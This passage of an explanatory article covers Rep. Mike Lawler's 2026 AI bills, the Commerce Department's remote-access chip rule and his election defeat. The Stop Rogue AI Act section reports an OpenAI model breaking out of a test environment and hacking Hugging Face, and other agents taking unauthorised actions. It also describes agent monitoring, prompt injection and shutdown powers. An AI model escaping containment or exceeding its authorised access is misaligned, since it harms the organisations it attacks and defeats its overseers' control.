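Baker McKenzie doubted that the Senate would give the Remote Access Security Act its own debate and vote, but thought it might pass by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that any senator can block. In June, Congress Docket's *H.R. 2683 Remote Access Security Act* still listed the bill's arrival in the Senate on 13 January as its latest action.

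That month Lawler offered the bill's entire text as an addition to a larger bill, apparently the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Members often do this with stalled bills because Congress passes a defence bill every year. The amendment kept the broad House definition and included none of the Senate's limits.

### The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026

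BIS restricted many of these rentals before Congress had given it the new power. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips knowing that they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. The rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

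"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that pool their resources over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's work among them.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that they will be diverted to unauthorised users. American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. In the earlier example, the Singaporean company's purchase would now need a licence because of the destination alone. If the seller knew about the plan to rent 5,000 chips to the Beijing company, the rule on data centres would also apply.

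If an operator buys chips for other customers and takes on the Chinese company later, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, which needs its own licence. Data centres already supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

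In December 2025 Senator McCormick said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" when foreign adversaries trained AI on American chips remotely. The November rule largely works around this problem by regulating the movement and use of the chips, without declaring every cloud rental an export. Lawler's bill would let BIS regulate the rentals directly.

| | Lawler's bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) | BIS rule |
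|---|---|---|---|
| **What may need a licence** | Remote access | Remote access | Export, re-export or transfer of chips, including a change of use |
| **Users covered** | Any foreign person | Users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Companies based in, or with a parent in, arms-embargoed countries or Macau |
| **Items covered** | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List | Advanced AI chips and related items |
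| **Services covered** | Any network access that meets the security test | Cloud infrastructure | Computing power above the threshold |

BIS wrote the rule for data centres abroad, and its focus on moving chips leaves a gap that the bill could fill. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia that have never left the United States, there has been no export, re-export or foreign transfer to license. Lawler's definition would cover that rental because it applies when the user and the chips are in different places. It would also let BIS act on rentals below the present threshold.

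The bill would also give BIS a firmer legal basis for restricting rentals. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies as "contestable", and a clear grant of power would leave less room for such disputes. An administration could still withdraw the restrictions, as Trump's did with the AI Diffusion Rule.

Lawler had argued for this kind of restriction for more than three years, but there is no good evidence that he brought the rule about. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The announcement did not mention Lawler or his bill. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive. Moolenaar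 welcomed it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as "an important step in keeping chips out of ill-intentioned hands", but also did not mention Lawler.

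## Other AI bills and statements, and the 2026 election defeat

Lawler's chip bills dealt with Chinese companies' use of American technology. In 2026 he also addressed the harm AI might do in the United States to workers, voters, children who talk to chatbots, and organisations that let AI systems operate their computers. He did most of this work with Josh Gottheimer, his Democratic partner on the Israel boycott bill.

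### Children, workers and voters

On 27 January 2026, two weeks after the House passed his Remote Access Security Act, Lawler introduced the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act. The bill would require companies that offer companion chatbots, AI programs that act as a friend or partner, to verify users' ages and get parental consent for minors. According to the Office of Rep. Mike Lawler's *Lawler Introduces Legislation to Protect Children From Harmful AI Companion Chatbots* (2026), the safeguards are meant to protect children from self-harm content, suicidal ideation and inappropriate interactions with systems that people often mistake for humans. His office called the bill bipartisan, although the only other sponsor it named was Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who introduced the Senate version.

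The announcement did not mention that age checks would reduce adults' privacy. A company can't identify the children without checking everybody, so adults would have to prove their age too. How much privacy they would lose depends on the method, since an identity document reveals far more than confirmation that someone is over 18.

In February Lawler and Gottheimer introduced the AI Workforce Training Act, which would give companies a tax credit for teaching employees to use, manage and build AI systems. The credit would be 30% of the cost, up to $2,500 per employee per year, according to Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*. A company would reach the cap after spending about $8,300 on one employee's training in a year. The Treasury, Labor and Commerce departments would run a campaign to tell businesses about the credit.

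In *Lawler, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Effort to Empower Workers* (2026), Lawler's office presented the bill as a way to safeguard workers from "being displaced" by AI. The credit would probably do less than that. It goes to employers for training current employees, so someone who had lost a job to AI would get nothing from it, and part of the money would pay for training that companies would have bought anyway. In his own statement, Lawler spoke more narrowly of helping Americans "compete for the high-paying tech jobs of tomorrow", while Gottheimer talked about AI changing work in general.

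On 13 May the two men also wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X Corp. about the midterm elections. *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026) summarises their questions about political bias, misinformation, transparency and the reliability of the sources that AI models draw on. They predicted that AI would play "a defining role in this election cycle". The letter proposed no rule, and two members acting alone can't compel a company to answer.

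Their August letter was more specific and put Lawler at odds with a Republican-led agency. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had published a draft policy statement meant to keep AI answers accurate and free of ideological bias. Lawler and Gottheimer feared that developers would stop guarding against discrimination to avoid being sued by the FTC. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Lawler Urge FTC to Protect Anti-Discrimination Safeguards in AI* (2026) gives the example of companies testing their models to make sure they don't recommend worse loan terms to Black-owned businesses.

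They asked the FTC for "an explicit civil-rights safe harbor", a promise never to treat certain good-faith measures as deceptive. These included steps to prevent unlawful discrimination, reduce harmful stereotypes and correct unequal error rates. They also wrote that companies "must not falsify facts in the name of fairness". If a developer adjusted a model to avoid a stereotype and this made some answers less accurate, the FTC would still have to decide whether the developer had acted in good faith.

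### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Lawler's last AI bill of the year was about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little or no step-by-step direction. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). Other agents took unauthorised actions in tests that summer.

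Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reported on 3 September that Gottheimer and Lawler were introducing the Stop Rogue AI Act that day. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives the date of introduction as 9 September. So the sponsors seem to have made the bill public on the 3rd, through the news site Axios, and introduced it in the House six days later. (The name may have been settled late as well. One supporter's statement still calls it the AI Agent Standardization and Security Act.)

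The bill would give NIST one year after enactment to publish standards, guidelines and best practices for organisations that use AI agents. They would cover:

- a continuous inventory, in a form that computers can read, of every agent on the organisation's systems
- proof of who built and who operates each agent, beyond the seller's word
- real-time monitoring for data theft, for agents that exceed their limits, and for prompt injection, in which someone plants text that tricks an agent into following the wrong instructions
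- tamper-proof logs of what agents do
- the ability to allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any time

Suppose an employee of an insurance company sets up an AI agent to answer her email and gives it her password. The company may not know that the agent exists, let alone that it can open customers' files. If the company followed the standards, it would find the agent, record who made it and what it could access, log its actions, and be able to cut off its access.

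The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, except federal agencies and the companies that sell to them. Gottheimer's office says the bill would require agencies and contractors to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents. Sabin wrote, more cautiously, that the bill "would push for" contractors to meet the standards when they bid for new work. Even the weaker version could have some effect outside government, since a company that changes its systems to win a federal contract may not want to run separate ones for other customers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, would work with NIST to add the standards to existing federal guidance.

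Three companies backed the bill: Palo Alto Networks, which sells network security; GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names; and Infoblox, which manages the domain name system for businesses. Two advocacy groups, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, also backed it. The companies know the subject well, but they could also gain business from the bill. Infoblox, for example, praised it for promoting standards built on "existing internet infrastructure like the domain name system", which Infoblox works on. This commercial interest doesn't make the standards a bad idea, but it makes the companies' support weaker evidence that the standards would work.

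Gottheimer used stronger language than Lawler, saying agents were "running loose in our networks" and calling this "a five-alarm security risk". Lawler said the country needed to keep track of which agents were in use, how much access they had and who was responsible for them, and that it could do this while still getting the benefits of AI. Gottheimer also called the measure "my bipartisan bill with Congressman Lawler", and his office presented it as part of his work on AI, so he probably led the effort.

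#### Would it have stopped the Hugging Face hack?

Probably not, although it might have helped someone notice sooner. The standards are for organisations with agents on their own systems, and two organisations were involved in the incident.

Hugging Face was the victim, and an inventory of its own agents would not have kept out someone else's agent. Monitoring might have detected the agent once it was inside, but so might ordinary security software.

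OpenAI was running the test, so standards on monitoring agents and revoking their access fit its position better, but it would have been free to ignore them. The contractor provision could have put some pressure on OpenAI if it was bidding for federal work, though it's unclear whether a rule about buying and deploying agents would cover a company's internal tests of an unreleased model.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which the California Democrat Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would regulate developers directly. Companies with the most powerful AI systems would have to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. They would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a shutdown of any system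 judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

This would have applied much more clearly to OpenAI. But officials can only order a shutdown after they learn that something has gone wrong, and a model can do a lot of damage before then. The duties to keep a working off switch and report incidents would probably have mattered more in July than the power to order a shutdown. The Lieu–Moran bill also gives the government a great deal of discretion over private companies' products, which the Stop Rogue AI Act avoids. Congress could pass both bills, since they don't conflict.

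### Federal rules and state laws

Congress was not close to passing either of them that September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. On 16 September, ten House members, including the Republicans Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Brian Fitzpatrick, wrote to House leaders to call for urgent action after the Hugging Face hack. Neither Lawler nor Gottheimer is among the signers listed in *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Their absence may mean little, because the organisers described the group as congressional leaders on AI and might not have asked anyone else.

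In July, Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require the developers of the most powerful AI systems to disclose risks, submit to independent safety reviews and report dangerous incidents. Lawler's CHAT Act would regulate one kind of product, and his Stop Rogue AI Act would mostly advise organisations that use agents. Neither would set general safety rules for the companies that build AI models.

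Republicans were also divided over whether federal law should override the states' AI laws. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, argued at a September 2025 hearing that the country could not keep producing advanced AI under "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" (Bloomberg Government, *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules*, 2025). Supporters of a federal override also worry about losing the lead to China, Lawler's main concern in his chip bills. Critics want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A consumer advocate quoted by Common Dreams, a progressive news site, said lawmakers should build a "regulatory floor" and not "wipe out state laws".

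In May 2025 Lawler voted for the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this pause by 99 votes to 1, so it was not in the final version he voted for in July. That November Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would try again by adding a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill.

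Lawler's May vote shows he was willing to accept the pause, but it's poor evidence that he wanted it, because the same bill contained the tax deduction he had been fighting for. He had used his party's narrow majority to get a higher deduction, though, and could have used it to fight the pause if he had strongly objected.

Lawler's 2026 bills show that he wanted federal action on chatbots and agents, but not whether he wanted it to replace state laws. A national rule on companion chatbots could do that or set a minimum for the states, and his office did not specify which when it announced the CHAT Act.

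### The 2026 race against Cait Conley

Conley, an Army veteran who had worked on counterterrorism in the Biden administration, concentrated on the cost of living, especially groceries and utility bills. She also supported a public health insurance option and a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. Late in the race she campaigned against undisclosed political money, at a town hall covered by Baratta (2026), in *Cait Conley Rocks Rockland County at ‘End Citizens United’ Town Hall*. (*Citizens United* is the 2010 Supreme Court decision that let companies and unions spend without limit on elections, as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.)

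Lawler ran on his record and his local roots. On CBS's *Face the Nation* on 1 November, he predicted victory and said his office had closed more than 10,000 constituents' cases and brought over $140 million to the district. He said Conley had "parachuted into this district from Virginia", according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He also cited an endorsement from Jared Golden, a Democratic congressman from Maine, and said 17 of his bills had become law. That count probably includes bills that passed as part of larger packages, as his office's earlier counts did.

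When the interviewer asked why voters should trust Republicans while prices were still rising, Lawler blamed inflation under Biden and the effect of the Middle East war on oil, CBS News reported. The question was awkward for him because the 2026 election was his first for Congress under a Republican president. In 2022 he could campaign on inflation as an opponent of the party in the White House, and in 2024 a Democrat was still president.

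Conley won on 3 November, as WAMC's *Democrat Conley flips New York's 17th Congressional District* (2026) reported. Lawler conceded that night. He told supporters that once Westchester's votes were in, "it's gonna be pretty clear that we will be short", according to Raw Story's *'We will be short'* (2026).

Facciola (2026), in *Lawler swept out by Conley, on a blue wave*, attributed the defeat to a very good night for Democrats, which Lawler's ties to the Hudson Valley weren't enough to overcome. This fits the history of the seat, which Lawler had held with the help of voters who backed Democrats in other races. He had spent two terms building a reputation as "the quintessential suburban moderate Republican", in the words of The Jerusalem Post's *New York pro-Israel Republican Lawler ousted by Democratic challenger Conley*.

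Money doesn't explain the result. Conley was already ahead in the polls in September, when NY-17 was the only district won by Harris where Republican groups were vastly outspending Democratic ones, as Baratta (2026), in *NY-17*, reported. PaidForPolitics' *New York’s 17th District* (2026), which compiles federal election filings, gives these totals for the general election:

| | Lawler | Conley |
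|---|---|---|
| **Outside spending on the candidate's side, to 25 November** | $19.3 million | $7.8 million |
| **Raised by the candidate's own campaign, to 14 October** | $10.3 million | $10.7 million |

Outside groups on Lawler's side spent about two and a half times as much as those on Conley's, and he still lost.

### AI and AI-industry money in the race

In the campaign, the candidates mostly brought up AI to attack each other. At a PIX11 television debate in October, Conley said she wanted "guardrails" to prevent mass firings, and that these would not happen with "Elon Musk's guy sitting in NY-17". Musk owns the company behind the AI assistant Grok. Lawler attacked Conley for consulting for Primer.ai, an AI company, and for not explaining her work there. He called her "the AI candidate for the AI industry", according to Campbell (2026), in *Elon Musk drops $500K on NY Rep. Mike Lawler’s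 reelection bid*.

Both accusations went further than the evidence. It is fair to ask what Conley did in her past consulting work, but that work doesn't show that the industry had "bought and paid for" her, as Lawler also claimed. Musk's group, America PAC, did spend $642,000 on Lawler's side, but that was about 3% of the outside money supporting him and well below the $1.7 million it spent on him in 2024. Its advertisements praised him on taxes and deportations, and it spent most of the money on finding his supporters and getting them to vote. Conley called the spending "dark money", which usually means money from undisclosed donors, but Musk's role was public. Lawler's campaign manager, Ciro Riccardi, replied that the law barred the campaign from coordinating with such groups and accused her of hypocrisy, since other groups were spending on her behalf.

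Musk also gave $10 million to the Congressional Leadership Fund, the House Republicans' main outside group, for its work across the country. The fund was the largest outside spender in NY-17, at $11.2 million. It may have spent some of Musk's money there, but it's impossible to tell how much, and he has large interests besides AI.

The AI industry was clearly involved in another New York race, a Democratic House primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a group funded by investors in OpenAI, spent more than $7 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written AI regulation. Groups partly funded by Anthropic spent more than $10 million for him (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). In NY-17, Leading the Future does not appear by name among the seven largest outside spenders on either side, but the industry could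 still have spent smaller sums or given money through other groups. The second-largest spender on Lawler's side, Safety & Affordability PAC, put in $5.7 million, and its donors can't be identified from its name.

### What happens to his bills

Lawler's bills, including the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse if they have not become law by 3 January 2027. The act's best remaining chance is probably to pass as part of a larger bill, which Lawler tried in June. If it lapses, another member would have to reintroduce it.

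The Commerce Department's November rule on data centres does not depend on his bill and will stay in force unless the department changes it or a court strikes it down.
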